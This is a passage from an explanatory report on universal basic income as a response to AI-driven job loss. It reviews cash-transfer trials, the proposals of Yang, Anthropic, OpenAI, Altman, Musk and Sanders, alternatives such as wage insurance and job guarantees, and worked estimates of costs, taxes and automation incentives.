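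Relying on volunteers probably affects the results most in Germany. About two million people applied for the pilot, and they may be more interested in basic income, and keener to show that it works, than other people. The random draw makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but it doesn't make the applicants typical of Germans. The rules also excluded couples and parents living with their children, and in the United States partners accounted for a good part of the lost working hours.

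### What the trials cannot show

The American, Finnish and German trials were temporary, like the negative income tax experiments, so they can't show how much people would work if the payments were permanent. This problem mostly doesn't apply to Alaska's dividend or the twelve-year group in Kenya, but the dividend is too small to live on, and the Kenyan recipients' choices are very different from those of an office worker in Ohio.

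No trial has included the taxes that would pay for a national scheme. Private donors funded the American, German and Kenyan payments, and Finland took the money from its existing budget. Under the universal payment of 12,000 with a 50 per cent tax described earlier, people would receive the money but keep less of each hour's pay. OpenResearch measured only the effect of receiving money, and the Finnish recipients kept more of their pay, not less. A scheme funded by high taxes on earnings would therefore probably reduce work by more than either trial suggests.

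Alaska's dividend seems to avoid the tax problem, but Jones and Marinescu warn that it still has a cost, because the state could have spent the money on something else. Much of the boost to local spending also came from outside the state, as the fund earns its money all over the world. If a country taxed some of its people to pay others, the taxpayers would spend less as the recipients spent more, so any extra demand for workers would be smaller.

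The effects on wages and prices are just as hard to test, because OpenResearch's recipients, like most of those in the 1970s, were scattered among many people who did not get the payments. If everyone in Dallas received $1,000 a month, rents might rise and absorb part of the money, and cleaners might refuse jobs they now accept. Or employers might pay less, as farmers did under the English Poor Law if Clark and Page are right. Even in Alaska the effect on wages is unclear, because Jones and Marinescu could not find a combination of other states that matched its hourly pay closely enough.

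The best evidence on prices comes from a GiveDirectly programme that paid about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households, a total equal to about 15 per cent of the local economy. Dennis Egger and colleagues found that prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent, and that households who received nothing also became better off because recipients spent their money nearby. But shops and workshops in these villages could easily serve more customers, so the finding on prices may not apply to housing in a crowded American city, where supply is harder to expand.

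The greatest uncertainty is how people would behave if machines had made jobs scarce. Except during the pandemic, every trial took place in an economy where most people who wanted work could eventually find it. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, describes how the OpenResearch results have entered the debate about AI and concludes that they challenge the claim that payments inevitably make people unwilling to work. That is right for today's economy, but willingness to work would matter much less if jobs were scarce. If 100 people want 90 jobs and five of them decide to live on their payments, employers can still fill all 90. It would matter more whether people without work could live well on the money for decades, and the American recipients' gains in mental health lasted only a year.

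## Proposals for payments to all citizens in response to AI

Several politicians and AI executives propose paying all citizens, either after AI has made jobs scarce or before then as a share of AI's profits. By December 2026 none of these proposals had become law.

### Andrew Yang's Freedom Dividend

The entrepreneur Andrew Yang made automation the main theme of his campaign for the Democratic nomination in the 2020 US presidential election. He proposed a "Freedom Dividend", a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every citizen aged 18 or over. People receiving some benefits would have had to choose between them and the dividend. Most of the new money was to come from a 10 per cent value-added tax, which businesses pay at each stage of production and largely pass on to shoppers. The payments would have started at once, whether or not unemployment had risen.

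Yang was seeking votes, but unlike most people who now make similar proposals, he did not run an AI company. He argued that automation had already destroyed four million American factory jobs, about ten times Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for robots alone. Chinese imports also eliminated many factory jobs, so Yang attributed too many of the losses to automation. He left the race in February 2020. The next month, Congress approved a one-off payment of $1,200 to most adults, but this was a response to the pandemic, and people with high incomes got less or nothing.

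### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes different measures for three levels of unemployment in the United States. The first level is about 5 per cent, a little above the rate in November 2026. At this level, the government would give people savings accounts that grow with the economy. A 2025 law already provides $1,000 accounts for children born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would extend the accounts to young adults starting work and people in occupations exposed to AI, and later to everyone of working age. Holders could spend the money on retraining or moving to a new job. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the plan, also proposes letting the accounts hold shares in AI companies, since they can now hold only index funds.

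These accounts would grow slowly. At a return of 7 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,400 after five years and $7,600 after thirty. Anthropic accepts that the accounts could not make up for losing a job soon.

At the second level, about 10 per cent unemployment, Anthropic would extend unemployment insurance and add monthly payments, which it calls "basic needs relief". These would go to people whose unemployment benefits had run out and to newcomers to the job market who had looked for work for some time without finding any. Anyone who took a job in a field short of workers, such as teaching or elderly care, would get more. The payments would be a guaranteed income for some of the unemployed. Anthropic does not suggest an amount.

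At this level Anthropic would also support rules that slow the replacement of workers, as long as they apply to every firm, because a firm that held back alone would lose business to its rivals. The Lancashire manufacturers who asked for a legal minimum wage after the riots of 1826 had the same problem.

The third level is unemployment above any historical peak, including that of 1933, when about a quarter of American workers had no job. Anthropic mentions a universal basic income only at this level, as one candidate alongside a public wealth fund, shares for workers in AI companies and much larger savings accounts. The money might come from capital gains, taxes on consumption or a levy on AI use. Anthropic says it is not yet ready to recommend any of these. It suggests that as unemployment benefits last longer, they should move towards the same amount for everyone instead of following each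 person's old wage, which would bring unemployment insurance close to a guaranteed income.

The unemployment rate is easy to understand and the government publishes it every month, but it doesn't rise when a graduate gives up looking for work and goes back to university. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages, labour's share of income and the size of the workforce as well, though it doesn't say how far these would have to fall before the next set of measures began.

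Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied the framework, puts the measures in much the same order. He would begin with incentives that keep people in jobs, and would accept some waste because he expects AI's productivity gains to make up for it. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he thinks a large part of the workforce would need long-term support, which could include a universal basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. He considers money an easier problem than purpose, which people would also need and which he thinks policy can't directly provide.

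Anthropic sells the technology whose effects it wants the government to cushion. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reports that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had promised $200 million for research into AI's economic effects and $150 million for a fellowship programme. The framework includes taxes on AI only at the third level, although Anthropic says it is willing to help fund its other proposals. On the other hand, limits on how fast firms replace workers would probably reduce its sales.

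### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and pay the returns to every citizen, much as Alaska's fund pays its dividend. AI companies would provide some of the starting money. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the paper doesn't settle how to fill the fund. It also doesn't specify how much each person would get. OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

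American payroll taxes, which fund most of Social Security, bring in less when wages fall. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's paper therefore suggests relying more on corporate taxes, on capital gains taxes for the richest, and possibly on a tax linked to automation.

The fund would not depend on a rise in unemployment, but other benefits would. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) explains that unemployment payments and wage insurance would rise automatically, without waiting for Congress to act, once the number of workers displaced by AI passed a set threshold, and fall again when conditions settled. But this would require measuring how many jobs AI had taken, which economists still disagree about. Anthropic's proposed trigger, the unemployment rate, is cruder, but a government could use it immediately. It would also treat people alike whether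 they lost their jobs to AI or to a recession.

OpenAI's interests resemble Anthropic's. It was preparing its own sale of shares when it published the paper, and had just raised $110 billion from private investors. Tech Policy Press calls the paper a "policymercial" and points out that it moves quickly from the lack of AI access in schools and libraries to a request for more energy infrastructure. A fund of AI shares would also give every voter a financial reason to want AI companies to do well.

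OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants in August to 14 outside projects, worth $1 million in total plus up to $1 million in free use of its models. One project, by the Progressive Policy Institute, will design "livelihood insurance", which would respond to broad changes in an occupation and so could reach people in a shrinking trade before they lose their jobs. The projects will report in 2027.

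### Altman's shares and Musk's "universal high income"

Sam Altman, who helped to pay for OpenResearch's trial of cash payments, proposed a form of shared ownership in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give a public fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in cash. He estimated that every American adult could receive about $13,500 a year after a decade.

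If the fund kept all its shares, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and more than half after 28. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI's value as $850 billion. At that value, OpenAI's first yearly payment would be about $21 billion in shares, or a little over $60 for each American.

Altman said in a May 2026 interview that he no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He now favours a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of the computing power that runs AI. In 2024 he suggested that people could use, sell or give away their share.

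Restrepo's model offers some support for this idea, because people who own some computing power share in the growth, while a fixed payment falls further behind. But a tenant who needs cash for rent would have to sell the computing power each month at the going price, which could fall quickly as chips improved. OpenAI sells access to AI, so Altman has a commercial reason to favor a payment that people would spend on it.

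Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and humanoid robots, makes the most far-reaching prediction and gives the least detail. He predicts that within ten to twenty years work will be optional, nobody will be poor and there will be "universal high income". Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Musk has called for the government to send the cheques. In Knight's account of his remarks, Musk doesn't say who would pay, how much people would get or what would happen to workers who lost their jobs before then. His company SpaceX was presenting itself to investors as an AI business at the time, so a forecast of abundance also suited its sale of shares.

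### Sanders's public stake in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on companies whose yearly sales from AI exceed $200 million, which they would pay by giving half of their stock to a public fund. Leddy explains that the bill's definition of AI business includes data centres, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics, and models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A company that also sold other things, as Google does, would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest.

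The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. If it paid out 5 per cent a year, it would distribute $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. That is close to Alaska's 2026 dividend and about a twelfth of what Yang promised each adult per year.

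The fund might not be able to pay that much at first. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from the companies' dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. If the companies paid out 1 per cent of their market value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in share prices. The government would lose no money of its own, but the payments would probably shrink.

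Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. A commission of seven would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that threatened many jobs. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The aims of control and money could conflict, since blocking a profitable product would reduce everyone's dividend.

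Sanders has long campaigned against the power of the very rich, and in late 2025 he called for a halt to data centre construction. "I'm not a Luddite," he said of the new bill, according to Fortune (2026). But he resembles the framework knitters of 1811, who also wanted a say in how owners used their machines.

The table compares the proposals:

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would receive | How much | When it would start |
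|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Mostly shoppers, through a 10% tax | Every adult citizen | $1,000 a month | At once |
| Anthropic, savings accounts | Government, possibly with AI companies' shares | Eventually everyone of working age | Not stated | At once |
| Anthropic, basic needs relief | Government | People without work or other benefits | Not stated | At about 10% unemployment |
| Anthropic, basic income or fund | Perhaps investors, shoppers or AI users | Not settled | Not stated | Above the historical peak in unemployment |
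| OpenAI, wealth fund | Partly AI companies | Every citizen | Not stated | No trigger |
| Altman, 2021 | Large companies and landowners | Every adult | About $13,500 a year after a decade | No trigger |
| Musk | Not stated | Everyone | "High" | When work is optional |
| Sanders | Owners of large AI companies | Everyone in the United States | About $1,000 a year | When the bill becomes law |

Anthropic would wait for very high unemployment before considering a basic income, and some supporters of basic income think that is too late. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, the association behind the German pilot, believes people should have a secure income before a crisis in the job market begins, Mureithi reports. Waiting saves a great deal of money if the crisis never comes. But a public fund takes years to build up, so a government that waited for mass unemployment before starting one would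 have to pay people from taxes or borrowing in the meantime.

### What governments have said and done

The children's savings accounts are the only American measure that has become law, and Congress did not create them in response to AI. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a national wealth fund but did not mention AI. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one. Since the order, the government has acquired stakes in individual companies, including Intel and IBM.

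In June 2026 Trump began to speak of a public stake in AI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates, that OpenAI would donate shares under one proposal, and that Anthropic was not taking part. A few days later Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", which he said would make the public "very rich". On 22 June, *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that he was still exploring the idea. Trump gave no amount, date or rule for who would be paid, and Stan noted that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans such shares.

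Vice President JD Vance said that Trump liked the idea of a public stake, but Vance himself objected to yearly cash payments. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* describes an interview in which he argued that redistribution makes poor people dependent on rich ones. He called instead for "pre-distribution", by which he meant giving ordinary people more bargaining power, as trade unions do. Anthropic uses almost the same word for its savings accounts, which would give people assets but no bargaining power.

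Sanders's bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Roll Call. Sanders said that AI companies' election spending against their opponents made it harder to negotiate with their executives.

The German government has only commented on the idea of a basic income. ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026) reports that Karsten Wildberger, the minister for digital affairs, called in October 2026 for a tax on revenue from AI. Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* adds that he was still considering a basic income as an answer to AI's effects on jobs. He had earlier called it part of the solution, but warned that people also need something useful to do. They "can’t simply stay at home watching videos endlessly without going mad", he said, according to osna.fm.

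Chancellor Friedrich Merz leads the Christian Democrats, who officially oppose a basic income. At the government's digital summit on 2 November, a journalist asked him whether Germany would need one if AI took people's jobs. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) reports that he had always been reserved about the idea and saw many disadvantages. But he added that AI would change work so fundamentally that the country would have to think about such questions in the coming years. The newspaper took this as a hint of sympathy. That seems generous, since Merz said only that the country would have to think about it, though he could have repeated his party's opposition.

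### Wage insurance, tax credits and other alternatives

The same companies also propose measures for particular groups of workers, including wage insurance for people who lose a job and can find only a worse-paid one. The government pays part of the difference, up to a cap and for a limited time. If a scheme covered half the loss, a clerk whose pay fell from $60,000 a year to $45,000 would get $7,500 a year. This gives workers a reason to accept a new job quickly instead of waiting for one at their old wage. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance gets more people back to work and pays for itself through savings on unemployment benefits and extra income tax, but notes less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find any job, or graduates who have never had one.

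Anthropic suggests encouraging employers to keep staff by paying tax credits over several years to firms that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles. Suppose a firm with 100 clerks would otherwise dismiss ten, and a credit of $5,000 per clerk persuades it to keep everyone. The government spends $500,000 to save ten jobs, or $50,000 each, because it also pays for the 90 clerks the firm would have kept anyway. Limiting the credit to workers with new roles reduces this waste, but officials then have to judge whether the roles are really new. Anthropic also warns that the credits could invite fraud and keep unproductive firms in business.

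OpenAI's version, which CFO Dive quotes, would pair higher taxes on capital with tax credits for firms that keep and retrain workers, similar to existing research credits. A related idea is to stop favouring machines in the tax code. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, whose proposals Anthropic summarises, points out that American firms can deduct the full cost of an AI system at once but face restrictions on deducting the cost of training workers. She would let them deduct all job-related training immediately.

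A government could expand unemployment insurance fastest because it already exists. American states pay people who lose their jobs part of their old wage for a limited number of weeks, and since 1970 a federal programme has added weeks when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic says these extensions often start late and unevenly, and wants them to begin automatically and on the same terms everywhere. During the pandemic, many states' outdated computer systems took months to add emergency payments and sent billions of dollars to the wrong people, so this reform would need new software.

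Anthropic cites studies finding that longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the recession after 2008 and the pandemic.

A shorter working week would share out the work that remains. Suppose an office needs 4,000 hours of work a week from 100 people, and AI cuts this to 3,200. The employer could keep 80 people at 40 hours or all 100 at 32. OpenAI proposes trials of a 32-hour week, and The Decoder reports that staff would lose no pay. The employer's wage bill would then stay the same, and staff would get all of AI's saving as free time. A rival that dismissed 20 people would save a fifth of its wages, so few firms would choose the shorter week without a law, a subsidy or a strong union. OpenAI also assumes that the work has shrunk. If it hasn't, paying the same for 32 hours as for 40 makes each hour 25 per cent more expensive.

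Under a job guarantee, the government offers paid work to anyone who wants it, so the scheme grows when private employers cut back. The National Commission of 1966 recommended a limited version, and a 2005 Indian law promised every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. Anthropic doesn't propose a guarantee, but for the highest level of unemployment it considers, it suggests spending some of the gains from AI on jobs caring for or teaching people, partly to fill existing shortages and partly to keep paid work available.

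Of all these measures, a job guarantee comes closest to addressing Wildberger's worry about people having nothing useful to do and the objection of Harold Daggett, the dockworkers' leader, that a basic income provides no purpose. But the government would have to find millions of jobs that people do better than AI, or that the public prefers a person to do. Otherwise, workers would know that AI could do their jobs just as well, and the work might not give them a sense of purpose.

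## What universal payments would cost and which problems they would solve

Yang's proposal to pay every adult $1,000 a month is the easiest of these plans to cost, because the amount would be the same whatever happened to AI. A public fund is harder to cost because its payments depend on how much it owns and how much of that it can safely pay out.

### The gross and net cost of $1,000 a month

The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, or roughly a tenth of GDP. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) put total American taxes at about a quarter of GDP, so funding the payments entirely with new taxes would raise total taxes by about two-fifths.

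The net transfer between people would be far less than $3.2 trillion, because most people would both receive the payment and pay some of the tax. Personal income is about 80 per cent of GDP, by Korinek and Lockwood's figures, so a 12.5 per cent flat tax on all of it would raise the tenth of GDP that the scheme needs. The table splits adults into five groups of 54 million. The incomes are invented, but their average of $96,000 fits total personal income, which includes benefits and employers' health insurance contributions.

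| Group | Average income | Payment | Extra tax | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $16,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | +$10,000 |
| Second fifth | $36,000 | $12,000 | $4,500 | +$7,500 |
| Middle fifth | $60,000 | $12,000 | $7,500 | +$4,500 |
| Fourth fifth | $96,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0 |
| Richest fifth | $272,000 | $12,000 | $34,000 | −$22,000 |

The richest fifth would pay $22,000 more per person than they received, or about $1.2 trillion in total. This is the scheme's net cost, the amount it would move from richer people to poorer ones. The other $2 trillion would go back to the people who paid it. But people in all five groups would pay an extra 12.5 cents in tax on each additional dollar they earned.

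### The size of the fund

Paying $1,000 a year to each of 340 million residents would cost $340 billion a year. To cover that, a fund that pays out 4 per cent of its value each year would have to hold $8.5 trillion, or $25,000 per resident. Paying out 4 per cent should usually leave enough of the returns in the fund for it to keep up with inflation. At that rate, the $7 trillion fund that Sanders wants would pay each resident about $820 a year.

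Building such a fund from taxes would be slow. If the government put in $300 billion a year, the investments earned 5 per cent above inflation and nothing was paid out, the fund would reach $8.5 trillion in about 18 years. Paying every adult $12,000 a year would take a fund of about $81 trillion, two and a half times GDP. A fund could therefore give people a share of AI's profits but could not replace their wages any time soon.

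### Which taxes could pay for it

About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a plain-language version of their research. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) As labour's share of output falls, wage taxes raise a smaller share of output. In their model, a wage tax can raise at most S/(1 + εS) of output, where S is labour's share and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of output when labour's share is 60 per cent, but only 9.5 per cent when labour's share is 10 per cent. That would not quite pay for the $12,000 payment, even if nothing were spent on schools or defence. Output might be far larger by then, so revenue in dollars could still rise.

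Governments would then need other taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the company that legally owes a tax from the people who end up bearing it, because a firm may pass the cost on through its prices. The main options compare roughly like this:

| Tax on | What officials would measure | Who would probably bear it | If wages shrink | If companies book profits abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
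| AI companies' profits | Company accounts | Shareholders, and customers where prices rise | Revenue probably grows | Much of the revenue escapes |
| Capital gains | Rise in an asset's value, usually at sale | Owners of shares and property | Revenue probably grows but swings with markets | Owners who live in the country still pay |
| Robots and computing hardware | Number, value or electricity use | Firms that use them, then customers | Revenue grows | Machines in the country still count |
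| AI use | Bills for AI services | Users of AI | Revenue grows at first | Depends on where the government collects it |
| Consumption | Sales to households | Shoppers | Revenue lasts as long as people can spend | Little effect |

A tax on AI profits does the least harm when it falls on what economists call rents, which are returns above the minimum investors need to invest. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, investors need 8 per cent a year, and the centre earns $2 billion a year. The first $0.8 billion is the normal return and the other $1.2 billion is rent. A 50 per cent tax on the rent takes $0.6 billion and still leaves investors with more than they needed. In practice, officials would struggle to tell rent from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

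*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) estimates how productive AI would have to be for the government's share of AI profits to fund a payment worth 11 per cent of GDP, close to the cost of $1,000 a month. If the government kept taking its current share, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as existing automation. If it took a third of the profits, 3.2 times would be enough. For a smaller payment of $1,000 a year to each resident, the same formula gives about 1.2 times. All these figures depend on how easily one kind of task can substitute for another, which nobody can yet measure for future AI.

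Profits that companies book abroad are harder to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country such as Britain that rents its AI from foreign owners. If a British firm pays a $100 million licence fee to an American AI company, the fee counts as a cost, so the firm's taxable profit in Britain falls by $100 million. A 10 per cent tax on the fee as it leaves the country would collect $10 million. In the simulation, ordinary company taxes and taxes on robots, computing and tokens raise little from this money, and only taxes collected where the money is earned reach it. In the model's worst case, a government promises a universal income without enough tax revenue, and its debt grows faster than the economy.

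Capital gains taxes fall on the people who have gained most from AI shares, but usually only when they sell. In the United States, a founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $10 billion owes no tax on the gain until selling them. Revenue would also drop in a stock market crash, perhaps when many people had lost their jobs.

Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing robots and computing hardware for now, because it would discourage investment that makes the economy more productive. They compare a tax on computing to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They assume that people will eventually share in the extra output, which took a long time in the industrial revolution. To tax robots, officials would also have to define what counts as one. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey the proposals and mention electricity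 as easier to tax, because meters already record its use.

A tax on AI use would normally be a tax on the tokens that models process. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of the idea, proposes charging a percentage of each customer's bill. The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, even if the model ran elsewhere. Wossnig reports several objections to a fixed charge per token, including that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens and could reduce the count. Prices are also falling fast. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens is 10 per cent of a $5 price, but 20 times the price if the price falls to 2.5 cents. A percentage of the bill avoids both problems, though revenue would fall with prices unless use grew as quickly.

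Korinek and Lockwood would charge the token tax to consumers but not businesses, for the same reason they oppose a robot tax. Exempting businesses would remove much of the revenue, because they buy most of the AI that replaces paid workers.

They prefer a broad consumption tax. Since consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, a 15 per cent tax on all of it would pay for $12,000 per adult. Someone who spent $20,000 a year before tax would pay $3,000 and end up $9,000 better off, while someone who spent $200,000 would pay $30,000 and end up $18,000 worse off. The tax doesn't penalise saving, and it works no matter where companies book their profits. But richer people spend a smaller share of their income, so the tax takes a larger share of poor people's income before the payment makes up for it. It also collects little from owners who reinvest nearly everything they earn.

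### Why firms might automate too much

A universal payment would keep people spending if AI took their jobs, but it might not slow the job losses. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) point out that workers are also customers, so replacing them reduces sales. A firm that replaces its staff keeps all the savings on wages, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

The model has N identical firms. A job costs a wage w if a person does it and c if AI does it, so replacing a worker saves s = w − c. Workers spend a share λ (lambda) of their income on the industry's goods, and those who lose their jobs recover a share η (eta) of their old wage from new jobs or benefits. So the industry loses ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales for each worker replaced, but the firm that replaced the worker loses only ℓ/N. Automation also gets harder as it goes on. If α (alpha) is the share of jobs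 already automated, fitting AI into the next one costs kα, where k is a constant.

A firm acting alone keeps replacing workers until s − ℓ/N = kα. If all the firms could agree to maximize their total profit, they would stop earlier, at s − ℓ = kα. The gap between the two values of α is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

Take seven firms with 100 workers each, a wage of $100 a day, AI at $30, λ of 0.5, η of 0.3 and k of $100. Replacing a worker saves $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales, of which the firm responsible loses $5. Each firm automates 65 per cent of its jobs, although 35 per cent would give all of them higher profits:

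| Jobs automated at every firm | Each firm's daily profit, compared with no automation | Daily income of its original workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No change | $10,000 |
| 35% | +$613 | $7,550 |
| 65% | +$163 | $5,450 |

If only one firm stopped at 35 per cent, it would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and would also give up savings.

A universal payment changes neither the $70 saving nor the $35 loss, because people receive it both before and after they lose their jobs. It makes workers and firms better off at every level of automation, but firms still choose to automate 65 per cent. If a payment only to people who lose their jobs raised η to 0.6, each replaced worker would cost the industry $20 in sales instead of $35. The gap between the level of automation firms choose and the level that is best for them jointly would narrow from 30 percentage points to 17, even though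 firms would automate slightly more.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated job equal to the loss it causes rival firms, which is $30 a day in this example. Each firm would then stop automating at 35 per cent of its jobs. To collect the tax, officials would need to know which jobs a firm had automated, and firms might move work abroad to avoid it.

Some of the assumptions matter a great deal. In the basic model, firms produce as much with AI as with people, so weaker demand lowers the prices of the same goods, which benefits customers who still have their incomes. The 35 per cent is the level a cartel might choose to maximise the firms' joint profits, and it is not necessarily best for everyone. In a version where AI also raises output, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their money measure understates how much people can buy.

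Few people spend half their wages on the products of their own industry. If λ were 0.02, the gap would shrink to about one percentage point. The argument therefore works only if many industries automate at once, but then some of the money saved on wages would return to firms as spending by shareholders and AI suppliers. Even if owners spent half their profits on the industry's goods, firms in the example would still automate 61 per cent of jobs.

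The model also leaves out governments and central banks, which can raise spending when demand is weak, as the National Commission of 1966 recommended. If displaced workers soon found equally good jobs, η would be 1 and the problem would disappear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the result as a vulnerability, not a description of what is happening now. In March 2026 they concluded that only an automation tax could solve the problem. In a more cautious November revision, they wrote that payments do not necessarily eliminate it.

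In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, the basic income campaigner Santens (2026) accepts the case for the tax but disputes their view of basic income. He would let firms avoid the tax by giving staff a four-day week at full pay, cutting prices, or paying the workers they displaced. Paying displaced workers would raise η, which a universal payment does not.

### Payments when machines do most of the work

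A payment fixed in dollars would soon become small relative to a fast-growing economy. If output per person grew by 10 per cent a year, a payment that started at a tenth of output per person would fall to about 1.5 per cent of it after twenty years. Growiec and colleagues therefore discuss tying payments to total output or to capital.

One paper compares a future in which people still have to do some essential tasks with one in which AI can do all of them. In the first, human work stays scarce and keeps a stable share of income. In the second, the shares going to labour and AI software both fall towards zero. Companies can copy the software cheaply, so the computers and robots that run it become the scarce resource. A token tax could reduce inequality in the early years, but its effect would fade as the software's share fell. Taxes on hardware, or public ownership of it, would keep working.

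If a government paid out a quarter of all income from capital, and capital received 40 per cent of output, the payments would equal 10 per cent of output. If capital came to receive nearly all output, the payments would approach 25 per cent without any change in the rule, while payments set at 10 per cent of output would stay at that share. This calculation covers only shares of income and leaves out how people would save or invest under such taxes.

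Korinek and Lockwood go further and imagine AI systems that own the capital and reinvest most of what they make. Taxes on wages and consumption would then raise little, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital. The best rate in their simplest model is 1 − β, where β (beta) is the value people put on spending next year compared with spending now. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 per cent. AI systems that turned $100 billion into $120 billion in a year would pay $4.8 billion and have $115.2 billion left to invest. With different assumptions about people's willingness to wait, the rate rises to about 11 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the AI systems pay their taxes.

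### Cheaper aid for fewer people

A government could give money only to those who need it. If the $12,000 payment shrank by 50 cents for each dollar earned, as in a negative income tax, only the poorest group in the earlier table would get anything. They would get $4,000 each, at a cost of $216 billion instead of $1.2 trillion. But people in that group would keep only half of each extra dollar they earned, before other taxes, and people in the middle would get no help.

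Aid could also go only to people affected by AI. Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, proposes insurance for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) suggests a surcharge on large firms' AI profits above what they earned before adopting AI, with the money going to workers with little wealth in exposed occupations. These workers would spend a larger share of the money than richer people would, which would support demand.

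Both plans need a way to decide who qualifies, and estimates of how many workers are exposed to AI differ enormously. The plans could also miss graduates who were never hired. A universal payment avoids these decisions, which matters more if AI affects many occupations at once. As long as job losses stay as limited as they were in 2026, targeted aid does more per dollar.

### Wellbeing without work

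Losing a job usually harms people beyond the lost pay. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, reviews studies of people who don't work or don't need to. In Denmark, which has generous benefits, deaths among workers who lost their jobs when plants closed were 79 per cent higher in the first year and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. Work also gives people status, a timetable and a sense of common purpose. In American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working, though some took more time off.

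Retired people mostly do well, however. In one study about 70 per cent felt much the same after retiring, and about 25 per cent felt worse and then recovered. Those who felt forced to retire did worse than those who chose to. Unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and were no longer expected to work, although their income and daily routine barely changed. A British study found that unemployment also hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are out of work, so the shame of unemployment might fade if most people had no job, but probably not if AI displaced only some workers.

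Chan and colleagues conclude that cash alone is far from enough, but their own evidence gives money a larger role than this conclusion suggests. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain predicted wellbeing better than the loss of status, routine or purpose did. A universal payment would address financial strain, the largest of these problems, but not the others.

Public jobs and voluntary work could help with those. Young men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, an American work scheme of the 1930s, lived about a year longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives. Older people who volunteer even an hour or two a week tend to have better wellbeing, though healthier people may be more likely to volunteer.

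### Ownership, bargaining power and dependence

Giving everyone $12,000 would not change who owns AI companies. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that American share ownership has a Gini coefficient above 0.9, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. In Wossnig's simulation, income taxes and a basic income hardly changed the Gini coefficient for wealth, while taxes on wealth cut it from about 0.63 to 0.15. The model simplifies how people own and save, but the direction of the result makes sense because people who live on their payment have little left to buy shares.

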